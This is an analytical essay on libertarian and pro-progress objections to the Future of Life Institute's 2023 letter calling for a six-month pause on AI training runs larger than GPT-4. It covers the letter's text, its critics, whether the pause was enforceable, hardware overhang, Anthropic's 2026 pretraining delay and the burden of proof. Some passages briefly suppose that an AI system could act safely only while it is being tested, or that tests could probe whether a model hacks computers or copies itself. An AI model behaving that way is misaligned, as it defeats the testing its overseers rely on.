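# How libertarians and advocates of technological progress answered the 2023 call for a six-month AI pause

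## What the letter asked for and who opposed it

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that presses for tighter control of AI and other technologies it regards as dangerous. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable large language model on sale. Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write, converse and answer questions. Over 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. Some of its most vocal opponents were libertarians, who want the state to do little beyond protecting persons and property, and writers and investors who want more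 new technology, sooner.

Press coverage began a week after the date on the letter, probably because of an embargo. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported on the letter for Fortune on 29 March, and Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, wrote the next morning that it had come out the day before. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), somebody shared the embargoed text on social media before the institute was ready.

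### The text, clause by clause

FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several AI-focused charities and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The other signatories did not help write it and first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Headline writers presented it as Elon Musk's plan, which overstates his role.

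The letter opens with the claim that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. Four questions follow. Two concern harms that the systems of 2023 could arguably already cause: flooding the public with propaganda and automating people's jobs. The other two concern the longer-term possibilities that nonhuman minds might outnumber and replace us and that we might lose control of civilisation. Both fall under existential risk, the usual name for a danger that could kill all humans or permanently destroy humanity's prospects.

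The drafters mixed the two kinds of worry. The letter's first footnote lists Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that escape human control, beside the "Stochastic Parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, on the ethical problems of existing language models. Bender objected on Twitter that the harms described in that paper had never been about AI being too powerful. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that four experts were unhappy to find their work cited. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes existential risk very seriously, devoted a section of *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* to the letter's mixing of the two worries. Mixing them also made the letter easier to attack, since an opponent could answer the part about jobs and ignore the part about control.

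FLI asked all laboratories to stop, immediately and for at least six months, any training run for a system "more powerful than GPT-4". A training run is the long, costly computation that produces a new AI model, as distinct from using or adjusting a finished one. Read literally, "immediately" would have applied to runs already under way.

The letter doesn't say how to measure a model's power. Nine days after the letter's date, FLI proposed a measure in its FAQs, the total compute used in a training run. Compute means the amount of computation used to train or run AI models, and also the chips that supply it. A pause could then apply to every run above some threshold, though FLI named no figure. The FAQs also restate the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is a slightly different test because a smaller model can be more powerful than a larger one. On either reading, FLI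 meant the pause for what it called a very small pool of developers.

The letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors. Kahn noticed at once that it gave no method of verification. If the laboratories could not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", but it did not specify which governments. This sentence turned an appeal to companies into a proposal for state action, and it was the part of the letter that libertarians had most reason to dislike.

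Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write a common set of safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside experts would audit them. A system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard of proof that critics later attacked heavily.

In parallel, developers were to help policymakers build up the regulation of AI. The list is long:

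- new regulatory authorities that deal only with AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of compute
- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic and of tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption

FLI conceded in the FAQs that the regulation the letter called for would take longer than six months to put in place, and on 12 April it published policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*. The regulation would also outlast the pause, so anyone who distrusts regulators had reason to worry more about the second half of the letter than the first.

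The drafters ended hopefully, describing an "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has. They added that society had held back other technologies before, and listed examples in a footnote: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities) and eugenics.

The letter said that its proposal "does not mean a pause on AI development in general." ChatGPT and every other product could stay on the market. The letter encouraged companies to keep refining their existing models, with accuracy, transparency and robustness among the goals. Nothing in it prevented laboratories from training as many new models as they liked at or below the level of GPT-4.

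### Who signed

FLI's PDF of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists the most prominent signatories, with Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, first and Russell second. It also lists Musk, who founded his own AI company that year, as well as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A few signatories worked in the industry that the letter addressed. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, and Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar were research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign the letter.

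Some early signatures were false. Asia Business Daily, in *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'*, cited a Guardian report that the list had included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun said publicly that he did not support the letter. Commenters on the LessWrong post *FLI open letter* had already noticed that Xi's entry misspelt "People's Republic". FLI blamed malicious additions made before it was ready to publish, said it had improved its checks, and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

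The number of signatures kept rising, so any total needs a date. Kahn reported over 1,100 on 29 March, Mathews more than 1,200 on 30 March, and Reuters more than 1,800 on 31 March. FLI's PDF gives 27,565 on 5 May, and a 2026 copy of the web page, which still invites people to sign, shows 31,810. However, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported over 30,000 on 31 March, more than FLI counted five weeks later. The newsletter may have included names that nobody had yet checked, or someone may have revised its page afterwards.

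### Who opposed it

Two economists at George Mason University in Virginia gave the libertarian case academic support. Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution and a column for Bloomberg, replied directly to the letter in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023). Cowen's long essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, came out two days before the press took up the letter, so it answers AI alarm in general. Cowen also passed on other opponents' arguments, and Mowshowitz complained of Cowen "amplifying every voice available in the opposing camp". Robin Hanson, the other economist, wrote *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) for Quillette, an online magazine. The article is mostly about the fears behind the moratorium and discusses the moratorium itself only briefly.

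Think tanks and magazines responded first. *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'* (2023), a short article by Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian monthly Reason, covered most of the objections that others later developed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, collected the opposition's arguments in *On Pausing AI* (2023) on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog whose stated aim is to keep politicians' hands off technology. He also wrote a short post, *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank that favours free markets. His co-authors were AEI's Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, which is not libertarian. The three had just served on an AI commission that the US Chamber of Commerce had assembled.

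The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) fits the label "free-market" less well. It describes itself as nonpartisan and wants public policy to speed up innovation, which can mean more government or less. Daniel Castro, who directs its Center for Data Innovation, wrote ITIF's reply, *The Sky Is Not Falling* (2023). He particularly objected to the letter's comparison of AI with cloning and eugenics. In *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, the Fortune columnist Meyer (2023) called Castro's center "a reliably pro-Big Tech think tank".

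Pro-progress writers are those who treat faster technological and economic growth as a central public goal, whether or not they are libertarians. The clearest example is James Pethokoukis, an AEI fellow who writes the *Faster, Please!* newsletter. In *No to the AI Pause* (2023), he made what he called a "pro-progress case" and ran an interview with Castro in the same issue. These circles overlapped a good deal, so the same argument appearing in four places in April 2023 did not necessarily reflect four independent judgements.

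The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman objected to the pause in a tweet that Fox Business reported in *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up* (2023). Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, later published a manifesto against the general alarm about AI. It ran to nearly 7,000 words, according to Guzman (2023) in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*.

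Several opponents who were not libertarians shared some of these objections. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, feared that China would benefit, but he also thought that the concerns about AI "could be understated", which puts him nearer to the signatories than to Castro (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). Bill Gates could not see who would stop or whether every country would agree to stop (Pringle, 2023, *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*). Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning (the technique behind modern AI), called the proposal a terrible idea on its first day in the news. He then argued against it in an online discussion with LeCun and explained his reasons in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*.

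Other critics did not object to regulation. Bender and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from harms already happening. Their complaint has little in common with Cowen's or Bailey's, although newspapers often covered them all in the same article.

### A freeze on research?

Several opponents described a broader proposal than FLI's. The AEI post described the letter as a call to freeze "deployment and research" on AI for six months. Thierer used nearly the same words on the Technology Liberation Front, but added the qualifier "giant". Hanson wrote of a moratorium on "AI research progress". The caption above Bailey's article refers to a pause on "A.I. research", though the article itself quotes the request correctly. Reuters, which had no stake in the matter, also wrote of a pause in research, so some of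 this wording is ordinary shorthand. A halt to the largest training runs would also have stopped some research, since some of it needs a model stronger than GPT-4.

The AEI post warns that a pause might delay the medical uses of AI that its authors had seen at the Cleveland Clinic, such as early detection of strokes and cancers. But FLI's letter would have let people keep using and improving all of those tools, so the pause could have delayed only benefits that depended on a still larger model.

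In the same days, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has warned of extinction for many years, argued in Time magazine that the letter did not go far enough and called for a complete and indefinite worldwide shutdown. His proposal added to the confusion about the letter. Hanson, Thierer and the AEI post each mention Yudkowsky within a sentence or two of the letter. Hanson distinguished the two demands, but the AEI post moves straight from Yudkowsky's talk of airstrikes on data centres to the remark that what needs a pause is "dystopian AI thinking". A reader could easily think the signatories had asked for something similar.

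### The sequence of events

The replies came in a burst of about two and a half weeks, with a second, looser round in early summer.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Cowen's long essay on existential risk appears | Upcarta, a listing site |
| 29 March | First press reports of the letter; Ng objects on Twitter | Kahn |
| 29 March | Castro's statement | ITIF |
| 30 March | Bailey's article in Reason | Bailey |
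| 31 March | FLI publishes its FAQs | Future of Life Institute |
| 3 April | Cowen's Bloomberg column | Cowen |
| 3 April | Gates speaks to the Reuters news agency | Pringle |
| 6 April | Orrell, Thierer and Meserole publish their post | AEI |
| 6 April | Schmidt speaks to the Australian Financial Review | Prakash |
| 7 April | Thierer's round-up; Ng and LeCun hold their discussion | Technology Liberation Front |
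| 12 April | FLI issues *Policymaking in the Pause* | Future of Life Institute |
| 14 April | Hanson's essay | Quillette |
| 6 June | Andreessen's manifesto | Guzman |

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The statement did not ask for a pause. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Altman, who had not signed the March letter, signed this one. Andreessen's manifesto followed a week later. On 22 June, Reason (2023) returned to the March letter in a longer article, which compared it to decades of failed predictions of famine, mass extinction and the end of oil.

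## Whether a six-month pause could be carried out and would achieve anything

Critics who called the pause impractical made one or more of three claims: that the laboratories would not agree to stop, that nobody could check or enforce an agreement, and that six months would change little even if everyone complied. These claims need separate answers, because a company could keep a promise that outsiders cannot verify, and even a fully enforced pause could achieve nothing.

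In his Bloomberg column of 3 April 2023, Cowen argued that a slowdown would accomplish very little while politicising AI development, damaging American national security and perhaps draining talent from some of the country's most innovative companies. A pause with little effect on AI development could still politicise it, because Cowen expected that harm to follow from the announcement itself. Even a voluntary pause, he thought, would attract regulators and Congress, who might then prolong it. The talent drain is harder to reconcile with a pause that has so little effect. Engineers who could go on refining GPT-4, building products on it and preparing its successor would have had little reason to leave during a six-month pause, though they might have left during a six-year one.

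Bloomberg's editors, who also opposed the pause, saw little harm in a brief, partial moratorium itself, but they feared it would grow into a general opposition to progress.

### Would the laboratories have agreed?

Andrew Ng thought that the laboratories would not stop unless governments forced them to, and that governments should not do so. Zvi Mowshowitz countered that a pause needed the consent of only a few chief executives, because he estimated that at most four organisations could train a system beyond GPT-4 within the next six months. He took the first step to be voluntary, and thought Cowen's question of whether a pause could win in American politics was irrelevant.

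Mowshowitz did not expect the pause to happen and thought its direct effect would be small if it did. He wanted it as practice for later coordination, which he thought had to begin while it still seemed too early. He argued that people most often fail to coordinate because they believe nobody else will, and that companies that had paused together once would know they could do it again when more depended on it. The physicist Jess Riedel, whom Mowshowitz cites, had made the same case using the example of the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to their own work with recombinant DNA.

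The letter also quotes OpenAI's own statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. Critics who thought such an agreement impossible even in theory were therefore more sceptical than OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from one.

Mowshowitz overstated his case when he wrote that nobody was suggesting political enforcement of the first step. FLI had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. Since Mowshowitz doubted that the laboratories would agree, a government moratorium was the more likely route, and Cowen could reasonably treat the letter as a political proposal.

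He also dismissed the objection that it would be illegal for companies to agree to a pause, calling it simply false. No law obliges a company to train the largest model it can, but an agreement among competitors to hold back a product is more difficult legally. The issue came up again three years later. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was one of the companies the letter addressed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down together and acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

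No laboratory announced the pause that FLI had requested. In September 2023, six months after the letter, Max Tegmark told the Guardian that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He said many executives had privately wanted a pause but were caught in a "race to the bottom" in which none of them could stop alone. He still considered the letter a success because politicians had begun to pay attention to the subject. The US Senate had questioned technology executives, and the British government had called a summit on AI safety.

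Tegmark had a motive to explain it that way, and nobody can check what executives told him in private. But 1,386 employees of leading AI companies later described the same problem, writing in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. The sceptics of 2023 were right that the companies would not pause. If Tegmark's explanation is also right, the companies refused because each expected the others to carry on, which was FLI's reason for asking all of them at once.

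### Checking and enforcing a pause

In its FAQs, FLI addressed enforceability by tying the pause to the total compute used in a training run and aiming it at a very small pool of developers. Both choices make a pause easier to enforce. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips in a few large buildings, which are easier to find than a new idea on someone's laptop. Mowshowitz thought training was by far the most promising place to apply a limit, because it is slow and expensive and needs scarce equipment, expertise and data. Once a model exists, a small group can build almost anything on top of it, and he saw little hope of controlling that.

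In September 2023, the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate in which people who mostly took the dangers of AI seriously discussed several difficulties with a pause. Scott Alexander (2023) summarised it in *Pause For Thought* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause, expected laboratories to exploit the definition of a forbidden model, for example by training one that had fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. She expected others to rent hardware in countries that had not joined. Enforcement would also get harder every year as chips became smaller and cheaper.

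Most of these difficulties take time to develop. Hardware does not shrink much in six months, and a company would be unlikely to set up a secret laboratory abroad to avoid such a short delay. But the loophole in the definition existed from the first day, and FLI had named no compute threshold that might have narrowed it.

The critics' point that no one had a working method of inspection has held up best. FLI wanted the pause to be verifiable, but in 2023 outsiders could have relied only on the companies' word, leaks from their staff and the companies' fear of embarrassment if they broke a public promise. That might have been enough for three or four famous companies over six months, but it would not have been verification in any strict sense. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement wrote that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development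 across the whole frontier.

Critics relied on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in Time when they discussed enforcement against an unwilling country. Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt with no exemption for governments or militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of AI chips, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

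Adam Thierer wrote that Yudkowsky had proposed that governments consider airstrikes on data centres, or even be open to using nuclear weapons. The claim about airstrikes is accurate but leaves out Yudkowsky's condition that an international agreement be in place and a country outside it build a forbidden cluster. The claim about nuclear weapons goes beyond the essay, which proposed accepting a risk of nuclear war, as nuclear alliances have done for decades, but not using the weapons to enforce the ban. An opponent could fairly reply that the difference is small when the data centre being bombed belongs to a nuclear power. Belrose was more careful than Thierer, quoting the sentence about airstrikes word for word as evidence that a long pause would tempt its supporters into war with countries that stayed out.

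That is a serious argument against a permanent global ban, but it has little force against asking a handful of companies to wait six months. Mowshowitz made the same distinction, agreeing that lasting government enforcement might be nightmarish but denying that this was a drawback of the initial pause. Alexander thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship. The usual problem with global treaties is that countries do not sign them or that the treaties do not work.

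### What could anyone do with six months?

People on both sides thought six months would change little. Alexander reported a common view that the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, a pause would have stopped nothing. Sam Altman lent this some support in April 2023, when he told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Mowshowitz, who favoured the letter, thought the pause would delay GPT-5 and perhaps similar systems at Google and Anthropic, but would affect the pace of progress very little. He wrote that if anyone expected it to do great damage to progress, either they or he had misunderstood something.

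So the value of the pause depended on what people did with the time. Daniel Castro argued in an interview in James Pethokoukis's newsletter that safety work can proceed alongside development, which would make it unnecessary to stop development for the sake of safety. Cowen asked whether it is possible to stop progress in AI while safety testing continues to improve. If testers learn mainly from new models, a pause would slow the improvement of safety testing.

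The testing of GPT-4 suggests that the answer to Cowen's question is yes for testing procedures, at least for a while. Before the model's release, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, probe it for dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz welcomed the exercise as a dress rehearsal but thought it inadequate as a test. The testers had a substantially weaker version than the final one, and they made only a modest effort to turn it into a system that acts by itself. Less than two weeks after the release, OpenAI changed what GPT-4 could do by giving it plug-ins, which connect a model to other software. Testers could have worked on all of these faults for six months without any model larger than GPT-4. Mowshowitz added that a much better test would still cost a tiny fraction of what training costs.

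It is less clear that a pause would have helped alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend for them. Belrose argued that researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that theorising before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that some of the older theory had turned out well. Amodei took a similar view to Belrose in his 2026 essay. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were not capable of acting coherently in the world or of significant deception. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei had a stake in the question, since he ran one of the companies that FLI was asking to stop, but his judgement is still awkward for the signatories because he now wants the industry to slow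 down.

Castro is right that developers can study safety while they build, and all the leading laboratories do. But he needed to show that the safety work would keep up, and doing both at once does not guarantee that. Amodei's case for slowing down in 2026 is that capabilities have advanced so quickly since the summer that work on preventing risks has fallen behind and needs time to catch up.

### Hardware overhang

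Another objection holds that a pause would leave the world less safe than before. Its usual name is hardware overhang (Alexander calls it compute overhang), meaning computing capacity that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI ability when it ends. It works like this:

1. AI improves partly because researchers find better methods and partly because chips get faster and cheaper, so that the same budget buys a larger training run.
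2. A ban on the largest runs may slow the search for methods a little, since researchers have fewer big models to try them on. It does not slow the chips.
3. When the ban ends, every laboratory can train on all the hardware progress of the intervening period at once.
4. Ability then rises in one leap, where without the pause it would have risen in smaller steps.
5. Small steps are safer, because people can find and correct faults in a weaker system before they meet a much stronger one.

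A longer pause could lead to a larger leap. Suppose the compute a laboratory can afford for its largest run doubles every six months. After a six-month pause, the first new run could be twice as large as one at the start of the pause. After two years it could be sixteen times as large, and after five years about a thousand times.

Mowshowitz thought the worry that a pause would lead to a larger jump in capabilities afterward applied to long pauses but not to this one. He pointed out that the laboratories would not leave their chips idle for six months, since they could use them for GPT-4 and then train GPT-5 with almost half a year's improvements in it. GPT-5 would be a somewhat larger step than otherwise, but developers already advance in steps because they release their flagship models at intervals.

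The objection becomes formidable if a pause lasts many years. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate, argued that an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the whole overhang at once or need ever harsher international pressure to keep it in place. Governments could in principle raise the permitted size of training runs in stages, but Belrose doubted that they would manage it, because political pressure to lift the pause as fast as possible would build once countries outside it began to catch up. The overhang may, however, be smaller than the objection implies. If companies expected a ban to last many years, they might buy fewer AI chips, and chipmakers might invest less in improving them.

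This argument only works if a sudden jump in AI ability is dangerous, so it was never a natural one for people who thought the danger was imaginary. It was most persuasive to those who already feared advanced AI but disagreed about the remedy.

### Simple, surgical and regulatory pauses

Few people defended the letter's actual proposal, which Alexander called a simple pause, in which companies would stop for a fixed period, starting now. The organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for it, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander thought they had signed it as a compromise, to show support for one or another of the stronger positions behind it.

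A surgical pause would begin just before AI becomes dangerous, because alignment researchers learn more from more advanced models. It would last slightly less than the leading laboratory's lead over its nearest careless rival. For a two-year lead, Alexander suggested a pause of 1.9999 years. The leading laboratory could do this alone, using its lead to work on safety. But perhaps nobody would know when the danger was near or how long the lead was. Alexander thought the argument for a surgical pause counted against a six-month pause beginning in 2023.

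In a regulatory pause, work on the largest models stops until governments have a regulator in place. David Manheim proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would readily approve small models and familiar uses and test the most advanced systems for danger, for instance by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Alexander warned that such agencies tend to block too much, stopping good things along with bad ones. A libertarian would end the argument there, but Alexander added that someone who fears the destruction of the world might accept that drawback.

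FLI asked for a simple pause but wanted it to serve the purposes of a regulatory one. Six months might have been enough for laboratories and outside experts to draft common safety protocols, but FLI admitted that regulation would take longer. Mowshowitz defended the six-month length as a guess at what people would accept. He thought nobody would agree to six years, and that six weeks "is not enough time to accomplish anything".

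### Anthropic's six weeks

Three and a half years after the call for a six-month pause, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) disclosed the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of a training run, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Lotz (2026), in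 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he would postpone the run further if necessary.

This refutes the strongest version of the claim that laboratories will not stop. A leading company put off its most important training run for safety reasons and said so publicly, in the middle of a race and less than two weeks after its stock market debut. The delay does not show that several companies would agree to stop together, which is what FLI asked for. Anthropic acted alone, for about a quarter of the time FLI wanted, and Amodei continues to call stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The delay resembles a small version of what Alexander calls a surgical pause, in which a leading laboratory gives up part of its lead at a late stage. There are some signs of wider willingness. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that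 Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, though doing so is much easier than delaying a training run.

The old problem of verifying a pause came up within hours, when a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell a real pause from an ordinary gap between training runs. The company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and need its chips for the later stages. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would expose such a public false claim. Anthropic has a better answer than any company had in 2023 because it now gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. Amodei regards this access as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Dave Karpf objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective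 because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas Anthropic's evaluators have no such penalties behind them.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated how much Anthropic's postponement of one training run delays dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic has not postponed its research, much of which AI systems now do.

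The same group has a higher opinion of a separate commitment by Anthropic to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. If Anthropic continued to do this as AI came to automate AI research, Lifland expects the waits to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These numbers all depend on the same model, so they don't independently confirm each other, and nobody has yet observed the process it describes from start to finish.

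The estimate of 2 to 3 days favours the critics who said that a halt to large training runs would accomplish little. Scaled up to a six-month pause, it becomes roughly nine to thirteen days. That calculation is crude, and it applies the conditions of 2026 to 2023, when people did nearly all the research. Still, FLI's proposal had the same gap, since it would have stopped the large runs and let research continue. The estimate does not cover Mowshowitz's hope that companies would learn to coordinate, or how much safer the delayed model will be, which was Anthropic's reason for waiting.

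Investors and other supporters of fast progress had begun to respond after the September essay. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who was the White House's adviser on AI until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that the two companies are the frontier, so they could avoid superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. Sacks opposed giving them anything in return, whether an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let them form a cartel, or a government approval process in place of product liability. This is a consistent free-market position, and it leaves a company free to do what Anthropic did in November. But it doesn't solve the problem Tegmark described, where each company would stop only if the others did.

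Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, defended slowing down, arguing that slower AI development would go more smoothly and so end up faster. The technology analyst Ben Thompson accepted in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that the companies might be sincere, but noted that a slower pace would also benefit them commercially.

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's price doesn't show what investors thought of the delay, especially since the essay contained much other news, but they evidently were not alarmed. Cowen had predicted that even a voluntary pause would draw in Congress. In this case Amodei himself invited Congress to act, setting out in the same essay five principles he wants it to write into law.

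## When a pause would end and who would have to prove safety

FLI asked laboratories to pause for "at least" six months, which left open when they could start again. The letter set no explicit test for ending the pause. It came closest with a general principle that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Some critics who saw little harm in a six-month pause objected strongly to this principle, because a laboratory that could not meet it could not resume.

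### The standard of proof

Within a month, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had worded its standard in four ways. Two are in the text of the letter, one is in a footnote, and the last is in FLI's policy brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023).

| Where FLI wrote it | What a developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Letter, on building powerful systems | Well-justified confidence in positive effects and manageable risks, with more confidence for systems that could have larger effects |
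| Letter, on safety protocols | Systems that follow the protocols are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" |
| Footnote to that phrase | Systems work properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" |
| Policy brief, on certification before release | The developer has taken appropriate steps against the risks, has disclosed any remaining risks that seem tolerable, and has a procedure for limiting their harm |

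In criminal trials, the prosecution must prove guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt" before the state can punish anyone. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) instead put the burden on developers, who would have to prove that their systems were safe. FLI claimed in a footnote that there was ample legal precedent for this, but its example comes from the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles ask for much less, only that AI systems not pose unreasonable safety risks. Most people consider driving a reasonable risk, even though cars kill people every day and nobody would call them safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

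The certification rule in the brief is milder and would have been much harder to attack, but FLI did not withdraw the stricter wording. In the same brief, it restated its request as a pause "until" laboratories have protocols that make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Writing those protocols, which the letter had proposed as a way to use the pause, had become the condition for ending it.

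Zvi Mowshowitz, who was glad that FLI had published the letter, called the burden of proof his biggest worry and thought it close to a de facto ban. He objected partly to its breadth, because FLI had mixed fears about jobs and propaganda with fears about losing control. A system that could never escape anyone's control might still fail the test by putting translators out of work. Mowshowitz would have let developers build a system once they were certain that they could contain it and that it posed no existential risk, and release it once they had published a robust risk assessment. His test covered fewer risks than FLI's, but it required developers to be "certain" rather than "confident", so it might have stopped just as much development.

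### Precaution and permission

The precautionary principle says that a new activity should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. The rival rule lets people go ahead until someone shows that they are doing harm. Its supporters often call it permissionless innovation, a name that Adam Thierer did much to popularise. The first rule blocks good technologies whose makers cannot prove them safe, and the second allows harms that nobody can prove in time.

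In spring 2023, nobody could prove that a successor to GPT-4 would be safe, or that it would be dangerous. Whichever side had to supply the proof would therefore lose the argument, so people who agreed about how little anyone knew could still disagree about the pause.

Bloomberg Opinion's *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023) quoted FLI's principle and called it "a formula for outright stagnation". It argued that no one can be fully confident that a technology will have only positive effects, and that innovation has always proceeded by trial and error. It also argued that the United States leads the world in digital technology partly because it did not constrain the industry in advance. On the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer called this "100% right" and thanked the editors for linking to his study when they made the point, so the two sources are hardly independent.

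The words "fully" and "only" are Bloomberg's. FLI wrote of manageable risks, which implies some risk would remain, and on a fair reading a system whose benefits outweighed its harms could pass. Part of the objection still holds, because a developer can't be confident about a system's overall effects without some idea of what people will do with it, and nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model beforehand. FLI's brief emphasizes that such models behave in ways their developers did not expect, which is a good reason for caution but also makes FLI's standard very hard to meet.

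### How a temporary pause could become permanent

Tyler Cowen complained that FLI showed no awareness of public choice, the branch of economics that explains government action by the incentives of politicians, officials and interest groups. In *The permanent pause?*, on Marginal Revolution, he quoted the letter's list of new regulators, audits and liability rules and granted that few people are against most of them. But he asked whether regulation ever works so well, even in simpler areas than AI, and how long it would take. He also asked how well the signatories expected Congress to handle the next debt ceiling crisis. He recalled a Washington saying that nothing in politics is so permanent as the temporary, and wondered sarcastically whether the result might be a regulator "as good as the CDC", the American public health agency that many people blamed for faulty tests and confusing advice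 during the Covid pandemic.

Cowen did not spell out the mechanism. A public choice economist would probably do so like this:

1. Companies or governments stop the largest training runs until developers can show that the next system is safe.
2. No developer can show it. Nobody can test a general-purpose system in every use, and a capable system might behave well only while people are testing it.
3. An official has to decide whether to end the pause anyway. Everyone will blame an official who ends it if an accident follows. Hardly anyone will blame an official who keeps it, because the people who would have gained from the missing technology never find out who they are.
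4. Meanwhile, some groups come to depend on the pause. Workers whose jobs it protects, companies whose older models face no new rivals and auditors who sell compliance all have reason to defend it.
5. The pause therefore continues, one extension at a time, although nobody ever voted for a permanent ban.

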